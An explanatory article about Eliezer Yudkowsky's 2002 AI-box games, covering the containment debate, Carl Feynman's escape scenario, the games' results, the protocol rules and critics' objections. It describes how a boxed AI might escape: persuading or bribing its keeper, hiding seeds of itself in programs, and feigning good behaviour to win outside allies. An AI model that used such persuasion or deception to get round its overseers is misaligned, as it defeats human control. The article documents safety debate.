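# Yudkowsky's 2002 AI-box games on the SL4 mailing list and their rules

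## What dispute led to the games?

The AI-box games of 2002 grew out of an argument about whether people could safely build a machine smarter than themselves by keeping it locked up until they trusted it. The argument had been running on mailing lists since at least 1998. An AI box is a sealed computer whose AI can affect the world only through one text channel to its keepers. In two private text chats, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, played the confined AI (the "AI party") and tried to talk another person, the Gatekeeper, into releasing it. The Gatekeeper alone decided whether to let the AI out. Nathan Russell played the Gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Both let the AI out, and the players made only the outcomes public.

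### The lists and the proposal

Yudkowsky signed *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), the message that announced his rules for the games, as a Research Fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It published his design study *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on how to build what he called a Friendly AI, one with goals that are good for people. He therefore already had a side in the argument, since confining an AI is at best a distraction if its safety has to come from its goals.

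Russell and McFadzean belonged to SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a moderated mailing list on advanced AI and the future. Yudkowsky had created it, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, and its first email went out in February 2000. A month before the first game, Yudkowsky (2002) told newcomers in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, where members would rather discuss advanced questions than repeat the basics.

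Much of the earlier argument took place on the Extropians list, an older mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome current human limits. Its members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to a Wikipedia passage in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) admired the list's "continuous sheen of futurism" but passed on a complaint that its members said too little about what to do now.

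The boxing proposal is to build the AI, run it on a machine that can only exchange text with its makers, and release it once they are convinced it is safe. In December 1998, Brian Atkins described a commercial version, with no plan to release the AI, in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)* on the Extropians list. In his version, a large company builds a superintelligent AI to beat its rivals and keeps it in a guarded room, cut off from the internet and other computers, with strict procedures for everyone who deals with it. Atkins thought this should contain the AI, barring television plot devices and wild discoveries in physics.

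Billy Brown had already sent Atkins six reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could be contained. Three concerned software. Nobody had managed to contain even human-written programs, a superintelligence would need faster machines running more complex code, and it would be a better programmer than its guards. The other three concerned people. Somebody would have to talk to the AI to find out what it was like, and it could persuade or bribe that person, or give them valuable programs with seeds of itself inside. It could also argue in court that it was a person and its owners were keeping a slave, or it could win over reporters. Brown said he had thought of this list in fifteen minutes, and asked what something far cleverer would come up with.

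In a second message, *RE: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, Brown (1998) asked what the company would do with the AI it had confined. The company might want the AI to write programs that no human can understand, to run on computers outside the vault, or to design machines that no one can understand, for people to build. Any use of the AI means taking something out of the box. Brown conceded that a transhuman AI, one that thinks faster and better than any human, might yield something useful, but expected only traps from a full superintelligence.

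The same difficulty came up again in October 2000. James Rogers wanted hard limits on an AI's resources until other safeguards were ready, and thought that even an AI running below its potential would be extraordinarily useful. Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, answered that an AI with no means of communicating is a "giant space heater", which its owners might as well switch off. He found it hard to picture a liberal democracy permanently confining an AI that could communicate and was begging for monitored access to just a web browser.

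### Carl Feynman's well-behaved prisoner

By June 2001 the argument had reached SL4, in a thread titled "Effective(?) AI Jail". Jimmy Wales posted a scenario there in which he was the jailer, confident that he could deal with a boxed superintelligence. Nobody is sure whether it is Friendly, because Yudkowsky has done his best with the design but may have made a mistake. Wales goes in to talk to it for thirty minutes. He carries no key, so persuading him would not be enough to free it. He types messages to it, including a threat to put eleven rounds through its processor.

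Carl Feynman replied on 15 June. He conceded that keeping an AI in a box is easy if the goal is never to let it out, but argued that an effective jail must also be able to release its prisoner, and asked when Wales would release the AI. He then told a story in which the AI gets out even though everyone is suspicious of it.

The first visitor leaves the box with stock tips that make him a billionaire. The second gets marital advice that reconciles her with her estranged husband. The third brings out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The fourth gets spiritual insights and founds a mass movement on them, and the fifth gets the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. During these visits, the AI never asks to leave and always seems very nice.

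Then the visitors start making requests on the AI's behalf. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI is allowed to run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to correspond with it about more theorems. The guru's followers demand counselling too and promise to hold a peaceful vigil on the jailer's lawn until they get it. The pharmacologist wants the AI to have a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and a supply of patients.

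Feynman asked whether, if the jailer still refused, the board of directors, the government, or a system administrator who had walked off with a backup tape would refuse too. In this scenario, somebody gives in, and the AI soon controls billions of dollars, has the trust of thousands of people and an organised following, and has rebuilt the brains of a squad of patients. By then, nobody can do anything about it if it stops being nice. Feynman concluded that people should build the AI Friendly in the first place, because no jail will hold a superintelligence for long once people outside really want to talk to it.

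He deliberately left mind control out of the story. He thought an AI could probably exercise it, but he knew some people disagreed, and an example that worked without it would be stronger.

A stricter jailer could stop the story at its first step by forbidding visitors to act on anything they hear. Brown and Fabulich had already replied that such a jailer owns an expensive machine and gets nothing from it. The AI's good conduct is a harder problem for the boxing plan, because an AI that means well and one that is biding its time would both behave as Feynman's AI does. People persuaded by that record to open the box can't tell from it which kind of AI they have.

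In Feynman's story, other people free the AI, so it would escape even if Wales walked out of the box unmoved every time. The story would therefore do little to change the mind of anyone who believed that one resolute keeper with sole authority could hold the AI.

### Two claims about one conversation

Yudkowsky had been making the claim about a single keeper that Feynman set aside. In *Re: Asimov Laws* (1999), he was almost certain that any superintelligence could get out simply by communicating with its creators. He reasoned that the human mind, at some level, consists of parts that interact fairly predictably, so a superintelligence could transform its guardian's mind until the guardian agreed. An oath would not prevent this, because it rests on reasoning and emotions that the AI could alter.

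Three weeks later Yudkowsky, in *Re: purpose of AIs* (1999), put himself in the guard's chair. He imagined a mild transhuman with sixteen times the processing power of a human and four times his own intelligence, running on an isolated computer that gave output only to a text terminal. He would start out absolutely determined to keep it in. He thought he could watch for anything peculiar happening in his own mind and smash the machine in time, so the AI would have to make each change too small to notice until his determination had gone. That might be a fair fight, he wrote, though if he let it talk and left the sledgehammer alone he expected to lose in the end. (In 1999 he also thought that letting it out was the correct thing to do, and that he would do so immediately, as its friend.)

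The dialogue that opens Yudkowsky's page of rules summarizes the dispute as an exchange between two speakers, Person1 and Person2. Person1 proposes sealing the AI in hardware with one communications channel to its original programmers, and keeping it there until they are convinced it is safe. Person2 replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but a transhuman AI would convince them to let it out, however secure the box, because "Humans are not secure." Person1 cannot see how talk alone could make him release the AI if he did not want to. Person2 answers that the AI would make him want to. Person1 insists there is no chance of this, since he can always just say no, and he cannot imagine anything even a transhuman could say to change that. Person2 then proposes an experiment in a private chat channel, lasting at least two hours, with $10 for Person1 if he holds out.

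Yudkowsky posted the dialogue to the Extropians list in July 2002, after the second game, under the question "Does this conversation sound familiar?" He wrote both parts, so it is one side's summary of the dispute, but Atkins's guarded room and Wales's eleven rounds are evidence that real people held the opposing view.

Further down the same page, Yudkowsky calls two claims "very strong". The first is his own claim that a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The second is the would-be keeper's claim that he cannot imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade him once he has made up his mind.

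Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "I can always just say no". Person2 accepts that the keeper is able to say no, which is true, but disputes whether the keeper will still want to after two hours of conversation. Being unable to imagine a convincing argument also does not prove that none exists. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky described a person in that position as having run a mental search that has not yet found a path.

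The two claims are also not exact opposites. A keeper might change his mind because he heard a good argument, without anything anyone would call a takeover. That would show Person1 was wrong about himself, but it wouldn't prove Person2's claim about a takeover.

Feynman's question about release exposes another problem with Person1's position. Person1 plans to open the box once the makers are convinced, which requires keepers whom evidence can persuade, but defends the plan by describing a keeper whom nothing can persuade. A box with the second kind of keeper may well be secure, but it is the permanent prison that Feynman had called easy, and the makers never get the AI they built.

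### Why a game and not another argument

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes how the first game began. Someone had suggested, for the "Nth time", building an AI and keeping it isolated in the computer, and Yudkowsky gave his standard reply about persuasion. The other person found it hard to imagine any words that would overturn something they had firmly resolved to believe, so this time Yudkowsky offered a test.

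Argument could not settle whether an AI could persuade Person1 to let it out. When Person2 suggests something the AI might say, Person1 can reply that it does not persuade him, and he is the best authority on that. Nobody can check Person2's claim that the AI would think of something better. A game tests Person1's prediction about himself. Michael Wiik, reading the rules in July 2002, called them ridiculous and was not sure what such experiments would prove. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that various people had been saying they would keep an AI in until it convinced them it was Friendly, and that they could not imagine anything it might say to convince them against their will. He wanted to show that they were wrong. In keeping with that purpose, he would play only people who actually advocated boxing a transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how one would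 persuade them.

A win would also cut short the debate about hardware. Colin Hales objected that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to talk its way out could not have been boxed in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected others to keep proposing to seal a whole lab as a larger box, or to train the AI in the open and box it afterwards. He wrote that all of this was moot if one could clearly demonstrate that the humans could not keep the AI in.

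Since nobody had a transhuman AI in 2002, a human being had to stand in for one, and the result needs an inference to carry it across. Yudkowsky's page leaves most of the steps unstated. They run roughly as follows:

1. A person resolves to keep the AI in and says that nothing it could say would change that.
2. A human being, with a text channel and a couple of hours, gets that person to let the AI out voluntarily.
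3. A transhuman AI thinks faster and better than any human, so through the same channel it could do at least as much.
4. A transhuman AI could therefore get that person to let it out, and the person's resolve was no safeguard.

To count against boxing in general, the argument needs one more step, from that person to the other people who might hold the job.

The third step implies that a stronger persuader should succeed if a weaker one does, but a weaker persuader's failure is little evidence about what a stronger one could do. Yudkowsky had once expected to fail. In the November 1999 message in which he called escape almost certain for a superintelligence, he added that he could not use such techniques himself, and that even with cooperation and a very intelligent target there would be only a 10% chance of success. It is unclear how he got from that estimate to staking money on a game; perhaps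 he thought that persuading one person required much less than transforming a mind. Later, when the Extropians were discussing AI-box games as role-play, he wrote that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance of winning, that too would have been "a fair answer to the question". But that answer would have been about human persuaders, and would have settled very little about the transhuman AI that Person1 and Person2 were arguing about.

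## What happened in the games?

Yudkowsky has described five games in which he was the AI party. He announced the first two in July 2002 and named both Gatekeepers. He mentioned the other three in 2008, near the end of *Shut up and do the impossible!*. In two of those three, the Gatekeeper kept him in the box.

| Date | Gatekeeper | Stake | Length | Did the AI get out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
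| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he stays in | Not stated (two-hour minimum) | Yes |
| Early July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he stays in | About four hours | Yes |
| Between July 2002 and 2008 | Yudkowsky gives no name | Gatekeeper pays, in the thousands of dollars, if the AI gets out | Not stated | Yes |
| Same period, two games | Russell Wallace in one; Yudkowsky gives no names | As above | Not stated | No |

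### Nathan Russell, March 2002

In the argument that led to the first game, Yudkowsky offered to pretend to be "a brain in a box" and to pay Russell $10 through PayPal if he failed to get out. Russell could resolve beforehand to believe whatever he liked, as strongly and as far in advance as he liked. Yudkowsky also said that neither of them was to reveal what went on inside, a condition he wanted in the "perhaps unlikely event" that he won. If he remembered those words correctly, he was not confident of winning.

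They talked in private, and Russell let the AI out. The handicap put none of his own money at risk, but by letting the AI out he gave up $10 that he would have received for refusing until the time was up. He therefore had a small financial reason to hold out and none to give in, though such a small sum doesn't show much about how he would have behaved with more to lose.

Yudkowsky does not say how long the game lasted. The players had agreed on a minimum of two hours, but Russell could have let the AI out earlier or continued past that.

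The public record of the game is on SL4. In his announcement of 6 July, Yudkowsky linked to four messages about it, numbered 79, 83, 87 and 92 in the list's March archive. The first and last are thirteen messages apart, so the list's members dealt with the matter quickly.

Yudkowsky published the basic facts (the players, the month, the handicap and the result) in 2002. His account of what he and Russell said to each other beforehand comes from the 2008 essay, which doesn't name Russell. The offer in the essay matches Person2's last speech in the 2002 dialogue almost word for word. Yudkowsky may have based the dialogue on his exchange with Russell, or he may have had the dialogue in mind when he recalled the exchange. Either way, the essay may not be a verbatim record of what they said in March 2002.

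### David McFadzean, July 2002

McFadzean, whom Yudkowsky calls a better-known figure in the community, knew the result of the first game. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he said he remembered Russell letting Yudkowsky out, but that this was not a proof. He was still convinced that nothing Yudkowsky could say would make him do the same.

Yudkowsky did not accept the challenge on those terms. He first asked whether McFadzean believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him either. McFadzean gave this some serious thought and answered that he couldn't imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to get him to let it out. Only then did Yudkowsky agree to play, for $20. (He calls this a bet, but by his own definition of the handicap it was again a one-way payment, from him to the Gatekeeper.)

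The extra question let the game test McFadzean's view of AI boxing as well as his view of Yudkowsky. His first statement was about Yudkowsky, and many people believe that a transhuman AI might persuade them even though no human could. A reader who commented on the essay in 2008 held both views. Beating such a person would show that they had underestimated Yudkowsky, but it wouldn't change their opinion of boxing. McFadzean had said before the game began that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him either, so a loss would count against that claim.

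McFadzean let the AI out too. The game must have taken place in the first six days of July, because Yudkowsky announced the result on the evening of the 6th. He linked to three SL4 messages about it, numbers 66, 68 and 98 in that month's archive.

Two days later, Hal Finney replied on the Extropians list that he would never have believed people with a seemingly firm commitment could change their minds in just two hours of conversation. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the game in which he convinced McFadzean had run into overtime, "around four hours total, I think". The Gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours, and the AI party could continue for as long as the Gatekeeper was willing.

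After two hours, McFadzean had still not let the AI out. He had met the only time requirement the players had agreed on, so he could presumably have stopped there and collected his $20. He kept talking for about two more hours, and during that time he changed his mind. Yudkowsky estimated the game's total length at four hours within days of playing it.

Unlike Russell, McFadzean knew before he played that someone had already given in. But because of the promise of secrecy, he could not study how it had happened.

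### Two conditions and no rule book

Russell and McFadzean played before Yudkowsky wrote the detailed rules he later published, though retellings often describe them as playing under those rules. Yudkowsky states that the only agreed rules in both games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and that he wrote the protocol after the second game, based on his experience. He announced it on 6 July, so he must have written it within days of McFadzean's game.

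The protocol's rules only partly show what could have happened in the 2002 games, although readers of the 2008 essay quoted individual rules to one another to show what each side could or couldn't do. The protocol has separate rules for the AI party and the Gatekeeper. Yudkowsky says that he voluntarily kept to the AI party's rules in both games, which forbid him, for example, to offer the Gatekeeper real money beyond the handicap. He says only that he wishes he had thought to specify the Gatekeeper's rules earlier. Russell and McFadzean were therefore freer than later Gatekeepers would be, but they still let the AI out.

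The public has to take Yudkowsky's word that he restrained himself in this way. The two Gatekeepers would know, but they could hardly comment without discussing conversations they had promised to keep secret.

The outcomes have somewhat better support. Yudkowsky named both men in a public message, and either could have contradicted him. Garret, a sceptical reader, complained in a 2008 comment on the essay that the only evidence of a win was the Gatekeeper's own statement, so even he assumed that the Gatekeepers had made one.

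The practical advice at the end of the protocol gives a small hint of how the games went. Yudkowsky tells players to type in their current times to check the difference between their time zones, and adds "Learned the hard way". Presumably, at the start of at least one of the two games, one player had to wait in the chat channel for the other. He also warns that typing may be slower than people expect.

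### The three later games

People then began to offer Yudkowsky money if he could convince them to let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he gives $5,000 as the typical offer. He had said he would play people who were sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI could not persuade them. These people did not seem to be, and he thought they were just curious, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, and then played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two.

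Yudkowsky gives no dates, names or lengths for these games. He had never got around to adding them to his page of rules, which still lists only two games. Until the essay came out, anyone relying on that page would have thought he had won every time. One commenter doubted that Yudkowsky could win against them and, halfway through the essay, decided to stake $2,000 against his $100. The commenter had known only about the wins, and became more sceptical after reading about the losses.

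The later games differed from those of 2002 in several ways. The sums were hundreds of times larger. Russell and McFadzean each passed up a small prize by letting the AI out, whereas a later Gatekeeper who did so had to pay thousands of dollars. The later Gatekeepers had also come out of curiosity and had not staked their view of AI safety on the result. The money may explain the two losses, but one of the three later games was a win, and three games are too few to separate the effect of the money from that of the other changes.

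Russell Wallace (not to be confused with Nathan Russell), one of the two Gatekeepers who held out, discussed his game in the comments on the essay. Another commenter had suggested that Yudkowsky would lose more often if a beaten Gatekeeper had to pay thousands of dollars. Wallace replied that he would not have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than finding out what would really happen, and that he had been too absorbed to think about the money. If there had been an earthquake, he wrote, he would probably have paused to work it into the scene before leaving the keyboard. He treated whether to let the AI out as a serious question throughout the game, but he was never on the verge of doing so.

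Wallace's account is evidence against the idea that the later Gatekeepers won by refusing to play along. It is weaker evidence about the money, because people don't always know why they held firm. He said he and Yudkowsky had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the protocol, and that there were "no cheap tricks involved". He can vouch only for his own game, since he was not present at the other four.

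Yudkowsky stopped after the second loss. He wrote that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, and it wrecked him for that day and the next.

In the comments he gave further reasons. He had run the original experiment partly because he thought he had an ability that he could never test in real life, and he wanted to know whether he was really giving something up for his ethics or just overestimating himself. The games let him find out, but going all-out against another person meant practising abilities he did not think he should practise. It had also occurred to him that his opponents probably did not understand what they were agreeing to, and so had not really given informed consent.

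### What the players kept private

The players have not published a transcript of either 2002 game or disclosed the arguments Yudkowsky used. On 9 July 2002, a reader calling himself Zero Powers asked whether the conversations were still secret. Yudkowsky replied that they were and that this was "part of the point", since he did not want readers deciding that they would have held out. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives its holder complete control of a computer.

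Yudkowsky was surely joking, but the joke suggests a single secret that would work on anybody, and he later said nearly the reverse. Someone noticed that he read Hacker News, a forum for programmers and technology companies, and posted a topic there called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky", which readers voted to the front page. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he felt obliged to say something and gave the hint that he had used no especially clever trick and "just did it the hard way". He adds in the essay that he did not bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment. The hint fits his record better than the joke does, because he lost two games and a secret that worked on anybody should have won them all. By 2008, the hint was all that anyone had convinced him to reveal about how he did it.

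Russell's and McFadzean's reasons for letting the AI out are private, as are the arguments used in the games. It is not public whether either man gave up on boxing afterwards, or whether they felt that they had heard a good argument or that something had overridden their judgement. Only the feeling of being overridden would resemble the takeover that Yudkowsky thought a transhuman AI capable of, but the published result would be the same in both cases.

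## What do the published rules say, and why?

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol as a guide for anyone who wanted to run another game. He grouped most of the rules by player and justified each group with one of the two "very strong" claims. The AI party's rules reflect his own claim about takeover through a text terminal, so the AI party has to win by what it types. The Gatekeeper's rules reflect the would-be keeper's claim that nothing could persuade him, so the Gatekeeper has to hear the AI out but may refuse it for any reason or none.

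Yudkowsky did not try to give the players equal chances. Under the protocol, they are trying to resolve a disputed question, and it is a legitimate answer that one of them cannot win. When Anders Sandberg, a member of the Extropians list, considered trying the scenario on his role-playing group, Yudkowsky asked him to label any results as role-playing, where players want both sides to have a fair chance. Sandberg replied that good role-playing doesn't need winners and losers.

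### What counts as letting the AI out

The AI party may not offer the Gatekeeper anything in the real world. For example, Yudkowsky rules out promising to pay the Gatekeeper $100 after the game or hiring thugs to threaten them. He writes that such solutions are creative but are not what the game tests. Within the story, the AI can promise anything. Strictly speaking, the three later games departed from the protocol because a Gatekeeper who lost had to pay, though this gave the Gatekeeper even more reason to refuse to let the AI out.

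An anonymous reader on the web forum LessWrong overlooked this rule in *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011). The reader supposed that Yudkowsky could threaten to have a Gatekeeper's family killed, and said that anyone would rather lose a few dollars than risk it. Another reader, JGWeissman, pointed out that the rules forbid this. The first reader was right that an AI could not carry out such a threat while still in the box, and that is a good reason for the ban. Without the ban, the human player could use powers that the AI would not have.

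For the AI party to win, the Gatekeeper must also let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. The AI party also does not win just because the Gatekeeper accepts something that a real AI could obviously use to escape, and Yudkowsky gives the examples of a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology factory and a supposedly input-only internet connection. The Gatekeeper could accept both and still win by never deciding to release the AI.

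This makes winning the game much harder for the AI party than escaping might be for a real AI. Neither the seeded programs that Billy Brown had warned of nor the gifts that Carl Feynman's visitors carried out would win an AI-box game. Yudkowsky suspected that people who were role-playing would want to let the AI escape by such a Trojan Horse. A Gatekeeper's victory therefore shows only that they did not agree to release the AI, though they may have given it everything it needed to get out.

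By default, the Gatekeeper plays someone with sole power to release the AI, so they cannot agree to let it out and then say that a superior has to approve. The rule helps the AI party by giving it only one person to persuade, but it also removes the board members, officials and system administrators who might have freed Feynman's AI against its jailer's wishes.

### The two-hour minimum

Before they start, the players agree on a minimum time for which the Gatekeeper has to listen. This minimum does not limit the AI party, and the Gatekeeper can release the AI before or after it has passed.

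Unless the AI party concedes, the AI cannot lose during the minimum time. Yudkowsky therefore forbids the Gatekeeper from arranging, for example, to have the AI's hardware destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom. Under this rule, Jimmy Wales could not have fired his eleven rounds until the two-hour minimum had passed. A Gatekeeper who stays beyond the two hours can still lose, as David McFadzean did.

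Later players have sometimes mistaken the two-hour minimum for a time limit. Datawitch, a software engineer who played the Gatekeeper against a housemate called Ra, writes in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) that a Gatekeeper who lasts two hours wins automatically. Datawitch let Ra out after about four hours. By that rule Datawitch had already won, but under Yudkowsky's rule the game was still going, so Ra won.

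The overtime rule favours the AI party only if the Gatekeeper chooses to stay. A Gatekeeper who wants to be sure of winning can leave when the two hours are up.

A Gatekeeper who leaves early breaks the rules but does not release the AI, so under Yudkowsky's protocol the AI party has not won. Tuxedage, a LessWrong member who later wrote revised rules, counted leaving early as a win for the AI. Some readers objected that the AI player could then win by being unpleasant, which is different from persuading someone to release a dangerous AI. One suggested calling such a game a draw.

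The duty to stay also applies only to the Gatekeeper. In a later LessWrong thread about playing by Tuxedage's rules, *ai box experiment are people still interested*, a prospective Gatekeeper noticed that the AI party could reply at random intervals, and admitted that half an hour in front of a blank screen would make them concede. They also thought the AI party could send two hours of insults. Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the AI party does not win by driving the Gatekeeper away. But if a bored Gatekeeper released the AI just to end the game, that would presumably count as a voluntary release.

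### Refusing to listen

The Gatekeeper may resist by logic, by illogic, by refusing to be convinced, or by dropping out of character. They can admit that the AI's argument is sound and reject it anyway. They can also say that there is no AI, only a person at a keyboard, and that they want their $10. This allows the Gatekeeper to just say no, as they said beforehand they always could.

The Gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI party until the minimum time is up. Yudkowsky rules out turning away from the terminal and listening to classical music for two hours. One Something Awful forum user thought the Gatekeeper could easily win by typing "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. The rules allow the "No" replies, but reading other pages is hard to distinguish from listening to music instead of talking.

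Tuxedage raised the closer case of a Gatekeeper who types "k" after every message without reading or considering it. He thought Yudkowsky's rules allowed this and also let the Gatekeeper check Facebook or chat with other people during the game. He considered the "k" replies against the spirit of the experiment and had found that multitasking broke the players' immersion, so his own rules forbid both.

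Readers disagreed about the change. One supported it, arguing that nobody would build an AI, put it in a box and then ignore it. Another preferred Yudkowsky's rules, arguing that a procedure for guarding an AI should not make things easier for the AI. A third thought the Gatekeeper should have to read the messages but not write clever replies or even full sentences, and would have accepted silence as an answer. Another concern was that a duty to consider every message would lead to endless quarrels over whether the Gatekeeper had done so.

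Yudkowsky's rules set no standard for the length or quality of a reply. A Gatekeeper who reads every message and answers "k" is refusing to be convinced, which the protocol explicitly permits. A Gatekeeper who does not read the messages may be able to argue that they are still talking, but winning that way would not support their claim that nothing the AI told them could change their mind, because they never found out what it told them.

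### A cure for cancer

The protocol forbids the Gatekeeper from disengaging by demanding the impossible, because a human player cannot do everything that a transhuman AI might do. Yudkowsky's example is a Gatekeeper who refuses to let the AI out unless it provides a cure for cancer.

The AI party has no such cure but can announce that the AI has handed one over, and both players then treat it as real. The protocol does not allow the Gatekeeper to reply that they tested the cure and it killed all the patients, because the AI party supplies the results of any tests. If the Gatekeeper tries this, the AI party can answer that the patients recovered, and that result holds within the game.

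The AI party decides what happened to the patients, but the Gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI even if its cancer cure worked. They might reason that a hostile AI would also cure cancer to get released, or they might break their promise without giving any reason.

Requests for time work the same way. If the Gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI party can announce that a week has passed and resume the conversation. A reader in *ai box experiment are people still interested* had planned to offer the AI its freedom in the very distant future, once people understood how minds work. The reader feared that the AI party would announce that five billion years had passed and people now understood, and so win in about twenty seconds. But a Gatekeeper does not have to keep such a promise. They can still refuse, though they can no longer give the unmet condition as their reason.

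The anonymous reader in *About the AI-Box experiment* thought the rule allowed an even quicker win. If the AI party can announce a cure for cancer, it could presumably announce a text designed to fire exactly the right neurons to make the Gatekeeper open the box. In reply, Oscar_Cunningham suggested a more precise rule, under which the AI can produce only what both players agree it could provide. Since the Gatekeeper does not believe the AI can take over a mind, the AI party would have to do that "the hard way".

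Sandberg had set a similar limit for role-playing in July 2002. A player should not be able to announce that the AI is using vibrations in its voice to fire neurons in someone's frontal lobe. The AI could give people computer code and suggest that they run it, but they could first examine it for years if they wished.

Under the existing protocol, the AI player can't win just by announcing that the Gatekeeper's character has read an irresistible text, because the person playing the Gatekeeper must really decide to let the AI out. Oscar_Cunningham's wording would still prevent an argument about this.

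The power to announce facts is still a considerable advantage. A real keeper could test the cure and might catch the AI in a lie, but a Gatekeeper has to accept the results that the AI party reports. The AI party also supplies the background, such as how the AI came to exist. One reader of the later thread noticed that the same person therefore establishes the facts of the imagined world and speaks for an AI that is free to lie about them. That reader wanted some way to tell the established facts from the AI's claims.

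### Who settles a dispute

Michael Wiik, who had called the rules ridiculous, asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, and suggested that the first lie could be agreeing to the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the Gatekeeper has final authority, "socially", over what violates the protocol. The AI wins only if the Gatekeeper sends the email saying that they let it out. The player therefore cannot cheat without the Gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky thought that getting this consent would itself show something.

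Requiring the Gatekeeper to confirm the result protects the Gatekeeper well, because they can refuse if the AI party offers money or claims victory over a carelessly typed phrase. It gives other people less assurance, since a Gatekeeper who took a bribe could send the same email as one who had changed their mind. A win obtained by bribery would not show that an AI confined to a text channel, with no money to offer, could have got out.

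### Secrecy

Neither player may reveal anything about the game except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky's first reason is that players then don't need to worry about public embarrassment, whether over the AI party's trickery or the Gatekeeper's stubbornness. His second is that if the Gatekeeper lets the AI out, doubters can't read the conversation and say it wouldn't have convinced them.

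In his reply to Zero Powers, Yudkowsky added that people who favoured boxing would "have a harder time logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". A published transcript would show one way of persuading one person, so readers could prepare an answer to it and feel safe, even though an AI might say something else to them. Datawitch took the rule to mean that Yudkowsky did not want to have to defeat every challenger.

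Privacy also affects how the game is played. Datawitch had told Ra many things they would not have wanted on LessWrong, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. Another reader added that an AI party playing in public might avoid embarrassing either player, and that the Gatekeeper would have a "HUGE incentive" not to become known as the sucker who let the AI out. On that account, secrecy helps the AI party. It also leaves outsiders with little to examine, which critics have objected to ever since.

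### Opponents, notice and variants

Yudkowsky would play only against convinced advocates of boxing, but other people could choose their opponents as they liked. His rule would have excluded Datawitch, who was certain before playing that a real superintelligence could escape and was surprised only that Ra could.

The protocol also asks players to announce a game publicly before they play it, which makes it harder to keep quiet about an unwelcome result. Datawitch, who understood the rule as a requirement to register the game on LessWrong, told only a few friends beforehand. A commenter who had "predictably" won as the Gatekeeper, and had not bothered to report it, wondered whether other winners had done the same. If so, the published games would make AI parties look more successful than they are. Hal Finney wanted to go further and have outsiders question the Gatekeeper in public before the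 game, and Yudkowsky said he would suggest this the next time he set one up.

Yudkowsky also suggests more elaborate variants, with a committee of Gatekeepers or a judge. Sandberg too imagined a committee, in one room with an audience, and the AI on a computer link. With several Gatekeepers, the players would have to agree beforehand whether the AI needed to persuade all of them or only a majority. A judge could take over some of the AI party's power to announce facts, for instance by deciding whether the cancer cure had worked.

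## What did critics say, and what can the games show?

People began posting objections to the Extropians list within a day of Yudkowsky's announcement. Most who replied there between 7 and 9 July 2002 accepted that the two Gatekeepers had let him out but disagreed about what that meant. The suspicion that he had made up the games came mainly from people on other forums.

### Objections on the Extropians list

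Michael Wiik doubted that the games would prove anything and asked what would happen if the AI party lied. Yudkowsky answered that the Gatekeeper has to confirm any release. That rule addresses an AI party who cheats the Gatekeeper, but not two players who deceive the public together, which later sceptics suspected.

Colin Hales questioned how an AI able to argue its way out could have ended up in the box in the first place. It would have to understand its gatekeeper's beliefs and experience, and Hales thought it could learn such things only by living in the world. He compared working everything out by abstract reasoning to learning the piano by correspondence without ever hearing one. If the AI's makers had instead copied an experienced AI into the box, the original would already be outside it.

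Yudkowsky replied that none of this would matter if people could not keep the AI in, but Hales was not satisfied. In his second message, Hales called the scenario nice as a game but flawed as a real situation. He also argued that confinement would be a terrible upbringing, because an AI that began life in a sensory lockup would learn about isolation and deprivation. He called this "A recipe to construct an AI worth fearing". He wanted the AI out of the box from its first day, learning niceness from people who were open with it.

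The first of these objections is much weaker now, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models learn a great deal about people from it before anyone connects them to anything. Hales's worry about upbringing is a reason not to build a box at all, and no AI-box game could test it, because the person playing the AI did not grow up in a box.

Hal Finney was impressed by the results but wondered whether the Gatekeepers had really been as committed as they said. He asked what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in. He proposed that other people put these questions to the Gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest further reasons for refusing. Anyone could then read the transcript of that discussion and see how firm the Gatekeeper had been, while the game itself stayed secret.

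Public questioning before the game would have given outsiders a baseline to compare with the result. It would also have changed the game, since a person who has defended a position in public has more to lose by abandoning it. Yudkowsky called the idea "a very interesting point" and added it to his page of rules as a reader's recommendation. He doesn't mention any public questioning in his account of the three later games.

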